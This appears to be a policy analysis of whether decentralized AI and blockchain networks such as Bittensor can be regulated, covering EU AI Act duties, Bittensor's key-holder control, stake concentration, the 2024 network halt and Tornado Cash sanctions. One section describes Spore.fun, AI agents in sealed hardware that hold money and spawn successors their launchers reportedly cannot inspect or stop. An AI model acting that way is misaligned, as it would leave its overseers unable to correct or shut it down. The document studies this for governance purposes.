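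The hardest case would be a run that nobody coordinated. The Commission says the collaborative itself might be the provider, but does not explain how to fine a group that has no legal form. *Why Decentralized AI Could Become Blockchain's Most Important Use Case* (Peltz and Lawrence, 2026) reports an interview with Adam Sternbach, head of legal at Yuma, a company that supports Bittensor. He called the liability questions unsettled but acknowledged that regulators are unlikely to accept that responsibility disappears.

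### What open-source release excuses

Covenant AI probably has few obligations under EU AI law, because it gave the model away. The provider of an open-source model need not keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. According to the European Commission, a model qualifies only if its license lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without payment. Its weights, architecture and usage information must also be public, and it must not pose systemic risk.

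The copyright policy and the summary of training content remain compulsory. Covenant AI has already disclosed much of what a summary would need. Lidin and colleagues name DCLM, a public collection of web text, as the source of about 1.09 trillion training tokens and break down the remaining 14.2 billion by type, such as code and mathematics. The copyright policy is more demanding because the provider has to identify and respect copyright holders' opt-outs.

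Paying contributors in tokens probably does not make a model lose its exemption. The European Commission's examples of monetization all involve users giving up money, attention to advertisements or personal data. Subnet 3 paid the people who trained the model and charged nobody to download it, so the tokens would not count as monetization, even though a successful release might raise their price.

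If a network kept its weights private by splitting them among workers, as Agora did, and sold access for tokens, it would fail two of the conditions, and its provider would owe every duty on the list. The provider might also be much harder to find than Covenant AI.

Exempting open-source projects from appointing a representative is sensible for hobbyists, but it complicates oversight of decentralized networks. A representative is someone in the EU whom the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can contact. The exemption removes that contact for foreign open-source projects, which are the ones most likely to lack an ordinary head office.

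### An order that worked

On 12 June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could make a company withdraw a model. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone, and said that one of them had reached hundreds of millions of people. Access returned on 1 July.

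According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off all its customers to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

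Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It understood the government's concern to be a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and it said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws. A single point of control makes a bad order as easy to enforce as a good one, which is the best argument for a network without one. But it also simplifies enforcement for regulators, who needed only one letter here because one company controlled every copy that customers could use.

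If the Commerce Department had wanted to withdraw Covenant-72B during training, it would have sent the letter to Covenant AI, which hosted the data and set the schedule. The company could have stopped its own work, and the run would probably have stalled, although others could have tried to continue from the intermediate versions it had published. After release, the letter would still have gone to Covenant AI but would have had far less effect. The company could have deleted its own copies, and Hugging Face could have taken down the page, but neither could have reached the copies people had already downloaded.

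That failure has little to do with the blockchain. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B in its own data centers and then released the weights. It would have the same trouble recalling the model, because no order to a developer can retrieve weights that are already public.

On a subnet that serves models, the natural recipient of an order would be whoever runs the website or programming interface that customers use. An order about nationality would be especially hard to follow, because a Bittensor account requires only a cryptographic key. Even a fully cooperative operator might have to turn everyone away, as Anthropic did.

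### The argument that nobody is there to regulate

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, offer the most developed case that decentralized AI defeats laws of this kind. They argue that licenses, audits, fines and prison sentences all work by telling someone what to do. This applies to preventive rules too. A law that requires safety "by design" still instructs a developer to do the designing. Hu and Rong identify four things that such rules presuppose:

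- **Identifiability:** there is a person or organization for regulators to address. Someone who releases a system anonymously may leave nobody to find.
- **Detectability:** regulators can observe whether that person complies. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, can prevent this.
- **Jurisdiction:** some authority has legal power over the person. Activity can move elsewhere, as Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021.
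- **Responsiveness:** the person can understand the rule and obey it, and obeying it changes what the system does.

The last condition contains two requirements, since a developer may be willing to obey but unable to change the running system. Hu and Rong therefore separate two failures. In an accountability gap, regulators cannot identify anyone to hold responsible. In an incapacitation gap, regulators can identify someone, but that person cannot alter or stop the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the source of cryptocurrency payments, which kept running after a court sentenced one of its developers to prison.

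The distinction is useful because the two gaps need different remedies. Identity checks might close an accountability gap but not an incapacitation gap. The distinction also separates a missing operator from the older problem of "many hands", in which blame is hard to divide because several people contributed to a harm. Covenant-72B had many contributors, but one company directed them.

Hu and Rong then describe six layers of an AI system that people can decentralize: the model's weights, its training, the computers it runs on, the "harness" of instructions and tools around it, the identity of whoever is behind it, and its ownership. They claim that "no single layer need be fully decentralized for governance to fail", because no single intervention can control a system that is partially decentralized in several layers.

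Their extreme case is Spore.fun, a set of AI agents that run in sealed hardware on rented machines, hold their own cryptocurrency and create new agents through smart contracts. Hu and Rong, who published an earlier study of the project, report that it has produced five generations of agents and that even the people who launched it cannot inspect or stop them. If so, Spore.fun has both gaps, or something close to them. But it is decentralized in nearly every layer, so it is poor evidence that partial decentralization is enough to create them.

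### Is partial decentralization enough?

Covenant-72B is a better test because some of its layers were open and others were not. Hu and Rong themselves cite it as an example of decentralized training.

| Layer | What was open | What somebody controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download and change them | Covenant AI decided when to release them |
| Training | Anyone with suitable hardware could join | Covenant AI set the data, schedule and size of the run |
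| Computers | Contributors supplied their own | Contributors exchanged updates through one company's storage service, Cloudflare's |
| Harness | Anyone can build their own | Covenant AI trained the official chat version |
| Identity | Contributors appeared on the ledger as numbered places | The paper names a company, nine researchers and a contact address |
| Ownership | Nobody can override a downloaded copy | Covenant AI could change the run while it was under way |

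Every layer was at least partly open, but there was no accountability gap, because a regulator could have found whom to contact on the first page of the paper. Two of Hu and Rong's other conditions were also met reasonably well. The company published its methods and results, so much of what it did was easy to detect, and the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the EU would be harder, but regulators have long had that problem with foreign companies.

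Responsiveness held during the run but failed after release. This left an incapacitation gap, which comes almost entirely from the first layer. If Covenant AI had trained the same model in a single data center and released the same weights, the gap would be just as wide. If it had kept the weights to itself at the end of an open run, the gap would be much narrower. The size of the gap here depends mostly on whether somebody still controls one of the layers, and very little on the layers' combined effect.

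Hu and Rong reply that a system need not be decentralized today as long as its operators can move it when regulators apply pressure, for example from a cloud company to a network of anonymous machines. The remaining central parts would then be replaceable conveniences. This argument is persuasive for serving a model, since moving a copy to another server is easy.

This argument is much less persuasive for training. Covenant AI's work on the run included preparing more than a trillion tokens of data, noticing that progress had stalled and deciding how to respond. Another team could take over, but it would need similar skills and could probably be identified and located too. Even Prime Intellect, which Hu and Rong's chart of the six layers places at the "fully decentralized" end of training, is a company.

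Hu and Rong's claim might still come true. After Covenant AI left, Steeves predicted that its departure would produce the first Bittensor subnets to "run headless", The Block reported. If a headless subnet trained a model as good as Covenant-72B, with nobody choosing the data or adjusting the schedule, that would be far stronger evidence for the claim than Covenant-72B is. The AI Office would then have no coordinator to contact about a model above its threshold.

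## Who controls a network that says nobody does?

In November 2026, any two of three keyholders could rewrite Bittensor's rules without a vote by token holders. The nonprofit Opentensor Foundation appointed all three and, according to Bittensor's documentation, also runs the computers that add blocks to the ledger.

### The master key

Whoever controls the "sudo" account on Bittensor's blockchain can make changes to the chain that no one else can make. Bittensor's *Governance* identifies the holder as the Triumvirate, a multisig that requires signatures from two of three Opentensor Foundation keys. Elsewhere, Bittensor describes the members as trusted developers who have held their keys since early in the network's history, and acknowledges that this is a "centralized model".

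The most important sudo power is replacing the runtime, the program that defines every rule on the chain, including how accounts work and who gets paid. Bittensor stores the runtime on the blockchain itself, so when the keyholders approve a new version, every computer that follows the chain starts running it, whether or not its owner agrees. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), an official account of a July release, tells node operators that they need no new software to keep up.

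On Ethereum, a general-purpose blockchain, by contrast, a rule change takes effect only if the people who run its computers install it. Noda adds in *Bittensor's 'Decentralization Theatre' Crisis* that several independent teams write Ethereum's software and that public comment on a change often lasts months. Vitalik Buterin, its best-known founder, has great influence but no key that can change the rules.

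Bittensor's *Release process* describes how the network is upgraded. An automated system builds the runtime, tries it on two test networks and, once a reviewer approves, uses its own key to propose it to the main chain. The upgrade takes effect only after two of the three keyholders also sign, so a thief who broke into the developers' GitHub account could not change the network with the automated key alone. The process offers little protection against the keyholders, who control sudo and could presumably sign a change outside it.

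Anyone can rebuild a proposed runtime from its source code and check that it matches the version awaiting signature. For one upgrade in late August, RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* recommends that the keyholders also run this check, but they can sign without doing so. Outsiders can therefore see a change before it is signed, but if they dislike it they can only complain or sell their tokens.

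Bittensor used to have another check. At first a single key held all the sudo powers. The developers then introduced the Triumvirate and a Senate, whose seats went to the 12 validators with the most stake, according to Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026). An attacker would then have needed to compromise a Triumvirate member and control most of the Senate, according to older Bittensor documentation. The developers have since removed the Senate's votes from the software.

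The foundation has given away some of its code, but this does not mean it has given away its keys. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reports that on 2 April the foundation transferred nine code repositories, including the main tools for using the network, to a new organization called Latent 11. By July, developers were working on the chain and those tools in one repository under another name, RaoFoundation. Whoever hosts the code can decide what goes into a proposed upgrade, but the upgrade still needs the Triumvirate's signatures to take effect.

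### The replacement that has not arrived

The developers have designed a system that would put votes back on the chain. According to Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), a change would start with one of up to 20 appointed proposers. It would fail unless it received two votes from the Triumvirate within seven days. If it passed, it would go to a review body of at most 32 accounts: the 16 with the most stake, and the owners of the 16 subnets whose tokens have the highest average price. An account that qualified both ways would count once.

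The reviewers could speed up a change or stop it, but it would not need their approval. If 75% voted in favor, it would take effect in the next block, and if 51% voted against, it would fail. Otherwise it would take effect automatically after a 24-hour delay, which objections could extend to 48 hours. With all 32 seats filled, stopping a change would take 17 objectors, because 16 is only 50%. If 16 objected and the other 16 did nothing, the change would go through. Taostats' *Governance* (2026) calls this outcome "Apathy".

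This would give large holders a veto that they lack today, if enough of them can organize within two days. But the Triumvirate would keep much of its power. Replacing a member would require a privileged decision, which the Triumvirate would have to approve, so nobody could remove a member unless at least two of the three agreed. The review stage would also have no effect until it had members, and accounts would need about 30 days of stake records to qualify for the 16 stake-based seats. Seats would go to keys rather than people, so a rich enough holder could take several seats by dividing their holdings among several keys.

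The launch date has slipped repeatedly. Early in 2026, Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, promised decentralized governance before the end of the year (TAO Daily, *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*). By May he was promising it for the summer (TAO Daily, *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*; "Const" is his online name). The developer l0r1s had proposed the code in November 2025 (*Governance*, 2025), and it entered the development version on 9 June 2026. Two days later, Taostats described it as unfinished and not yet on the developers' test network.

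Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), an unofficial draft edited on 19 June, wrongly described the governance system as "live as of June 24th, 2026". Learn Bittensor's page, updated on 3 August, warns that the system is not on the main network and that sudo remains in use.

In early November, Bittensor still described its release process as relying on the Triumvirate's signatures. Bittensor's *Releases* lists no launch of the new system through October, and the next numbered upgrade, v487, is about service credits and more secure wallets. The three keyholders were therefore very probably still in charge in early December 2026.

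### Who runs the ledger's computers

A blockchain is hard to censor when many independent parties can add blocks to it. On Bittensor, only approved operators can, a design known as proof of authority. According to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, the approved computers take turns producing blocks, and a block becomes final once more than two thirds of their voting weight accepts it. Other people can run computers that check the chain and pass on transactions, but this does not entitle them to produce blocks, and neither does owning TAO or grading miners' work as a validator.

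Learn Bittensor's *Questions and answers* names the Opentensor Foundation as the ledger's operator. The sudo keyholders can add or remove approved operators through a privileged change, so they ultimately decide who runs the ledger as well as its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the white paper's promise of censorship resistance, and the network's operators did restrict the chain in an emergency in 2024.

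When Steeves announced early in 2026 that he had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive, he acknowledged that the chain was not fully decentralized, TAO Daily reports. The foundation ran key nodes and paid for development, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. TAO Daily treats this as a weakness now that governments are beginning to notice Bittensor. The network's dependence on the foundation also gives those governments leverage over it.

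The foundation planned to spread the nodes among several organizations within six months. Bittensor's documentation, which the developers rebuilt in July, still lists the change as planned for "roughly the next year". Under the plan, token holders would back candidates with their stake, and the chain would select operators from those with enough support.

### "Decentralization theatre"

In April 2026 Sam Dare, one of Bittensor's most successful builders, accused Steeves of running the whole network. Dare's company, Covenant AI, operated three subnets: Templar, where contributors trained Covenant-72B; Basilica, for computing power; and Grail, for fine-tuning. On 9 April he announced on X that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. In the statement, which The Block quotes, he called Bittensor's promise that "no single entity controls it" a lie.

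Dare called the Triumvirate "decentralization theatre". He said Steeves controlled it in practice and made changes "without process and without consensus". He accused Steeves of suspending new tokens to Covenant's subnets, removing the company's power to moderate its own community channels, and declaring its infrastructure obsolete. He also alleged that Steeves had sold tokens during disputes to pressure the company.

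Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block, writing "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions" and saying he had no privileges "beyond what normal TAO holders have". He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running and were withholding almost all of their miners' pay. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He did not respond to the charge that he controlled the Triumvirate.

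Steeves's denial is probably accurate if it means that he could not cut off a subnet alone. Bittensor has a setting that stops new TAO from reaching a chosen subnet, but changing it requires sudo, which takes two signatures. The change would also leave a public record, and neither The Block nor TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* mentions Dare pointing to one. But if Dare was right that the other keyholders did whatever Steeves wanted, needing a second signature would not have stopped him.

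Steeves could also reduce Covenant's income without sudo by selling subnet tokens, because the amount of new TAO a subnet received depended on trading in its tokens. Any holder can sell, but few own enough to make much difference. Steeves also had at least one power that ordinary holders lack. He acknowledged temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts in a Discord channel because he thought Dare was removing honest criticism.

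Fish, who owns Subnet 51 and supports Steeves, claimed that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, found developers for Dare and given him Templar's owner key for free. Fish offered this as proof of Steeves's generosity. If it is true, it is also evidence of his influence, because it means that the network's co-founder started its best-known training project and gave it to Dare.

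Several other subnet owners rejected Dare's account, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. They knew the network well, but their income depended on confidence in its tokens. TAO Daily itself serves the Bittensor community.

Dare had money at stake too. TAO Daily reports that he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, and that the two main transfers came within hours of his announcement. Yellow also puts the sale after the announcement. Noda puts it before, which would be worse for Dare because his buyers would not have known what he was about to say. The ledger's timestamps could show which order is correct. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, and later to about $262.

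The sale is a good reason to distrust Dare's motives, but it has no bearing on how many keys control the network. Bittensor's documentation supports his central complaint about the structure, though it doesn't establish that one man controlled all three keys.

### Did one man launch 38 of 41 upgrades?

The best-known evidence for one-man control came from Tao Papers, a website that appeared the same day as Dare's statement. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* reports that the site published internal documents and a ledger analysis by several whistleblowers. According to the site, 38 of the 41 network upgrades between 2023 and 2026 (93%) came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, which also supplied the first signature. The other signers allegedly added theirs within minutes, without public discussion.

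Noda attributes this figure to Covenant AI's own statement, apparently by mistake. Yellow and Unchained both trace it to the website Tao Papers, and neither reports checking it, so their reports count as only one piece of evidence.

Part of the claim should be easy to test. The ledger records which key proposed an upgrade, which keys signed it and when, so anyone could count the upgrades and check the timing of the signatures. But the ledger cannot show who holds a key or who controls the server that sent a transaction. Linking the 38 upgrades to Steeves would require the internal documents or a witness.

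Even if the count is right, it is weaker evidence than it seems, because somebody has to prepare every upgrade, and on a small team that may well be the same person each time. The speed of the other signatures would be more worrying, because nobody can properly review a new runtime in a few minutes. The signers may have reviewed it privately beforehand, but if they had not, the multisig protected the network against a stolen key but not against a mistake or abuse by the person who prepared the upgrade.

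A new count would be less informative, because an automated key now submits every proposal. The keyholders have also become busier. Bittensor's list shows at least 12 upgrades from July to October 2026, or about three a month, compared with an earlier average of about one a month if Tao Papers' total is right.

### Taking a subnet away from its owner

Covenant AI's departure led to a change in who can own a subnet. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reports that Steeves complained that nearly everything on Bittensor could change except a subnet's owner key, so an owner could leave and still collect 18% of the subnet's new tokens. His solution was "conviction", a score that people earn by locking up a subnet's tokens to support a particular key.

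July's upgrade gave these scores the power to transfer ownership. If a subnet was more than a year old and the scores of all its supporters together exceeded 10% of its tokens, the key with the highest score became the owner. Scores take time to build. For tokens that stay locked indefinitely, Arbos's figures imply:

score = tokens locked × (1 − e^(−days/43))

A lock therefore reaches about 63% of its full score after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. The current owner has an advantage because locks supporting the owner's key count in full immediately.

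The 10% rule let a challenger with a small score win if other people's scores helped to reach the total. On 14 August the network replaced it with a requirement that one key reach 18% by itself, according to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)*. If a million tokens counted towards the threshold, a challenger who locked 250,000 of them indefinitely would reach the required 180,000 after about 55 days.

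These rules make it harder for an owner to abandon a subnet and keep the income, but they also make subnets harder to regulate. The owner writes a subnet's scoring rules and is often the nearest thing it has to an operator. A regulator might persuade an owner to add safeguards, only for an unidentified investor to take over two months later and remove them. Steeves suggested that token holders could pass a subnet to "another team, or agent", which apparently would allow an AI agent to manage it.

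Token holders can now replace a subnet's owner, but they did not vote for the rule that allows this. TAO Daily reported in May that takeovers could begin only after a sudo transaction. The August revision was another runtime upgrade. The three keyholders could presumably abolish the rule in the same way.

### Who owns the stake

Lui and Sun's records of 121,567 wallets also show that, in the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake that decides miners' pay. The richest 1% held less than half in only three subnets.

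These percentages make the stake look more concentrated than it was. Some subnets in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, far more than the default 256 places, so the totals must include many that had since left. Also, most wallets belonged to miners, who need little stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet.

The number of accounts needed for a majority is easier to interpret. In Lui and Sun's snapshots over time, it stayed near 1% to 2% of wallets in the median subnet, which on a full subnet of 256 would be about three to five accounts. They also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration used in antitrust cases, by squaring each holder's share and adding up the results:

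HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The average across subnets was 0.138, about what seven equal holders would produce (7 × (1/7)² ≈ 0.143). Bittensor would narrowly count as unconcentrated under the antitrust standard that Lui and Sun quote, which sets the threshold at 0.15. But that standard is meant for companies competing for customers. If seven equal holders grade a market's work, any four of them can form a majority by cooperating.

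One person can own many wallets, so the true concentration may be higher than measured. A validator's stake can come from thousands of small supporters, but the validator still decides how to score.

Lui and Sun recommend ignoring any stake above the level of the 88th-percentile wallet. In their simulations, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%. However, a large holder could evade the cap by dividing the stake among several wallets and paying a few extra registration fees.

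They call the danger a "51% attack", after the attack on Bitcoin in which someone with most of the computing power can reverse transactions. The analogy is misleading, because stake does not decide who produces Bittensor's blocks. Someone with most of the stake in a subnet could favor certain miners but could not reverse a payment. Stake would matter much more under the planned reforms, since it would help choose the block producers and half of the reviewers.

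The data stop just before the redesign of February 2025, which gave each subnet its own token. Concentration may have fallen since then, because older and larger subnets in the study tended to be less concentrated. No comparable study of the redesigned network seems to exist.

More recent figures are incomplete. According to Bittensor's notes for a July release, nearly half of all TAO was on the root network, which sits above the subnets. In September, Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* reported that Yuma, a subsidiary of the crypto group DCG, had passed $200 million in staked assets. That equals about 9% of TAO's total market value in November, although the $200 million may include subnet tokens.

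### What the concentration gives a regulator

A regulator looking for the people in charge of Bittensor's rules can start with the foundation, an ordinary organization that has employed staff and consulted Canadian lawyers. Bittensor's governance page does not name the three keyholders, but the foundation appointed them and presumably knows who they are. The regulator is less certain to find the people who influence an individual subnet.

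| Who | What they control | Can a regulator find them? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudo keyholders | The chain's rules and the list of block producers | Probably, through the foundation |
| Block producers | Which transactions enter the ledger | Yes, the foundation |
| A subnet's owner | The subnet's task and scoring rules | Sometimes; Covenant AI was public, but an owner can be just a key |
| A subnet's largest stakeholders | How much its miners earn | Sometimes; Yuma is public, but many are just keys |

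Like Bittensor, the Agora training run was open to strangers, but its entry service gave Pluralis a similar point of control.

There is therefore no accountability gap for Bittensor's rules, but controlling the rules gives the keyholders little control over the AI. They could stop a subnet from receiving new TAO, but they could not delete a model from a miner's computer or prevent the miner from selling access to it elsewhere. They also could not look up customers' prompts, which the ledger does not record. The power to change the chain's rules does not make the keyholders legally responsible for every model a subnet produces, although it might make it harder for them to argue that they were bystanders.

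This control may not last. In May, Steeves was planning to dissolve the foundation, which would leave regulators to deal with the keyholders individually. If the new voting system is also introduced, blocking a change will still be easy, since it will take only two members of the Triumvirate, but making one will be harder. If a regulator ordered the Triumvirate to cut off a harmful subnet, a majority of the reviewers could cancel the decision, and the regulator might not know who any of them were.

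## Can a regulator switch such a network off?

On 2 July 2024 the Opentensor Foundation stopped every transaction on Bittensor about 35 minutes after a theft began. It could do this because it ran the computers behind Bittensor's ledger. The US government had much less success with Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the source of cryptocurrency payments. The program's developers had given up the power to change its code two years before the government sanctioned it in August 2022. Tornado Cash lost most of its users but ran throughout the sanctions, which the government lifted in March 2025.

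### How the foundation stopped Bittensor

The theft started with a fake update to Bittensor's software. An attacker used leaked credentials in May to upload it to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code, according to *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) by Manifold, a company that helped contain the theft. The update sent users' secret keys to a web address that closely resembled the foundation's own. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that people who downloaded it between 22 and 29 May and then staked or transferred tokens probably gave away their keys.

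The attacker used the keys on 2 July. The foundation and Manifold between them give this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:06 pm | The theft begins, according to the foundation |
| 7:20 pm | The attacker starts moving TAO to Ethereum over a bridge |
| 7:26 pm | The foundation notices an abnormal volume of transfers |
| 7:31 pm | Manifold and the bridge's team close the bridge |
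| 7:41 pm | The foundation puts the computers that confirm transactions behind a firewall, in "safe mode", and transactions stop |

A bridge takes tokens on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. The attacker moved 3,000 TAO across before the bridge closed, then sent in 10,000 more without realizing it was shut. That trapped nearly a third of the roughly 32,000 stolen TAO, which were worth about $8 million. Manifold acknowledges that this was mostly luck, since outsiders happened to warn it in time. Manifold also dates the first large thefts to 7:15, which would make the foundation's response nine minutes faster.

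When The Block published its report on 4 July, the chain had finalized nothing for about 35 hours, and the foundation was still reviewing its code before a gradual restart.

The foundation could therefore switch Bittensor off in 2024. The method was crude, because it froze every holder's tokens to stop one thief. The foundation was also willing to act because the thief was robbing its own community, but it might resist an order that hurt token holders. Still, an organization that can freeze a network 15 minutes after noticing a problem would have trouble persuading a court that it has no control.

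The foundation still runs those computers. Its plan to share them among several organizations would make the network harder to switch off, but a regulator would not need all of them to cooperate. A block becomes final only when more than two thirds of the voting weight accepts it, so operators with one third could stop the chain from finalizing blocks by going offline. If nine organizations had equal weight, a regulator would need to persuade three. The other six might then try to replace those three, so a lasting halt would take more effort than the one in 2024.

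### Code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that observers can't tell whose money is whose. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) explain how it works in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, the currency of Ethereum. The user's software generates a secret number, computes a scrambled fingerprint of it and sends the fingerprint with the deposit. A smart contract adds the fingerprint to a public list.

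Later, the user sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the fingerprints without revealing which one. If the proof is valid, the contract pays 1 ether to any address the user chooses. Because everyone in a pool deposits the same amount, the amounts can't be used to link a withdrawal to a deposit. If 1,000 addresses have each deposited 1 ether, someone guessing which deposit matches a given withdrawal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

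A new address has no ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and topping it up from an old address would reveal the link between the two. Relayers, who never hold the user's money, solve this by submitting the withdrawal and paying the fee in return for a small cut, for example 0.02 ether out of 1.

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US appeals court opinion, describes how the developers gave up control of the pool contracts. They could update the contracts until 2020, when they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could change or remove at least twenty contracts, including the pools. The developers then set up a DAO with its own token, TORN. Its members can vote on new projects and some optional features but cannot alter the pools.

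After 2020, a regulator had no key it could seize or firewall it could order to stop the pools. Around 7,500 computers each kept a copy of Ethereum's ledger, including the contracts.

### What the sanctions achieved

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury alleged that users including the Lazarus Group, which hacks for North Korea, had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. The entry named the project's website and 37 of its contracts. Three months later OFAC replaced it with an entry that named 53 Ethereum addresses.

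None of this affected the code, so the sanctions could work only by influencing the people who used Tornado Cash or carried its transactions. The effect on users was large. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, with transactions down 72% overall. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83% over a shorter period, up to October 2022.

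Cristodaro and colleagues report a larger fall, of more than 90% within a month, on Ethereum and two other blockchains. Their figure for Ethereum is probably too high. They give a pre-sanctions average of more than 3,800 deposits a week. That would come to more than 500,000 deposits over the 136 weeks from January 2020, but their table lists only 201,751 on Ethereum up to June 2025. The average may describe a busy stretch rather than the whole period. The New York Fed's average fits the total much better.

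The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues write that Ethereum's pools had held more than 200,000 ether and lost over two thirds of it within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest held more on average after the sanctions than before. The table of deposits and withdrawals in the first study helps to settle this. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each pool, and multiplying by the size of the deposit, gives the balance in June 2025:

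(1,294 × 100) + (1,531 × 10) + (2,944 × 1) + (4,139 × 0.1) ≈ 148,000 ether

That is a loss of roughly a quarter from 200,000, not two thirds. The pools still held enough money to hide transactions, though among fewer users. Brownworth and colleagues found that the number of new addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to about 70.

Most of the pressure came through ordinary companies. The main websites went offline, which left users without an easy way to reach the contracts. Some exchanges refused money that had passed through the mixer, and major wallets blocked its site or displayed warnings. Use of the mixer also collapsed on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that this happened because wallets applied the same compliance software to every chain.

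Neither study could compare Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that was not sanctioned, or measure how many people switched to other tools. Dutch police also arrested one of the developers in the same month, which may have frightened some users away. Still, activity fell so sharply in the week of the announcement that the sanctions were very probably the main cause.

It's less clear that the sanctions deterred the right people. In the first eight weeks after the announcement, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $63 million, and only 75 of them had made a deposit before. The others may not have belonged to new users, because anyone can open a new address, but the deposits show that determined users had no technical difficulty. A law-abiding person who wants privacy has more to lose from breaking sanctions than a North Korean hacker does, so the hackers were probably among the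 last to leave. Sanctions on an AI marketplace might likewise drive away ordinary customers and leave those who want something that other providers refuse to supply.

### One willing company was enough

Several parties handle an Ethereum transaction before it enters the ledger, and any of them can refuse it. Right after the sanctions, Ethermine, one of the companies then assembling Ethereum's blocks, stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions. Since a change in September 2022, Ethereum has picked a "proposer" at random for each block. The proposer usually buys a ready-made block from a specialist "builder", who decides which transactions go in.

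Brownworth and colleagues found that just 12 builders made about 79% of the blocks they studied. Even so, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose between September 2022 and the end of 2023. Many builders seem to have been waiting for legal clarity. After a US district court upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including its transactions. By the end of the year, one company, Titan Builder, was handling nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the big builders still accepted.

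Titan made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks between February and December 2023. If it had been the only builder willing to carry a transaction, and if its blocks had come at random, the average wait would have been:

1 ÷ 0.106 ≈ 9.4 blocks, at 12 seconds each ≈ 113 seconds

Almost nine tenths of the industry could refuse a transaction and delay it by only about two minutes. Brownworth and colleagues call this resistance to censorship fragile because it relied so heavily on one company, Titan. They have a point, but Titan's departure would not necessarily have ended the resistance, because smaller builders could still have carried the transactions and a proposer can build its own block.

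Proposers could have refused as well. They can't see what is in a block before choosing it, but they know who built it, and some consistently avoided blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), by two of the New York Fed study's researchers, reports that the two largest proposers, with about 40% of blocks, kept accepting such blocks even though they paid 15% to 23% less in fees. The researchers concluded that some large companies resist censorship on principle.

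Bittensor offers no such second chance. If the foundation's computers refused a transaction, its sender could not turn to a more sympathetic block producer.

### The sanctions lose in court

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury and won their appeal in November 2024. The main sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership normally includes the right to stop others from using it. Nobody can stop anyone from using the pool contracts, so in his view they are not property and OFAC had no power to sanction them. He added that the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from using them.

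The Treasury had argued that its own definition of property covers contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that even these must be ownable, and that a smart contract of this kind is neither a contract nor a service. The Treasury also compared the pools to patents, which earn money for their owners. But the pools paid their creators nothing, and the fees that TORN holders could earn came from a separate relayer registry, which could still be changed.

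The ruling would be little help to Bittensor, because Willett distinguished contracts that somebody can still alter or disconnect from those nobody can, and any two of Bittensor's three keyholders can rewrite its rules. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* makes the same point about the many DAOs that keep some control over their networks. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that making a contract upgradeable may bring it within OFAC's reach.

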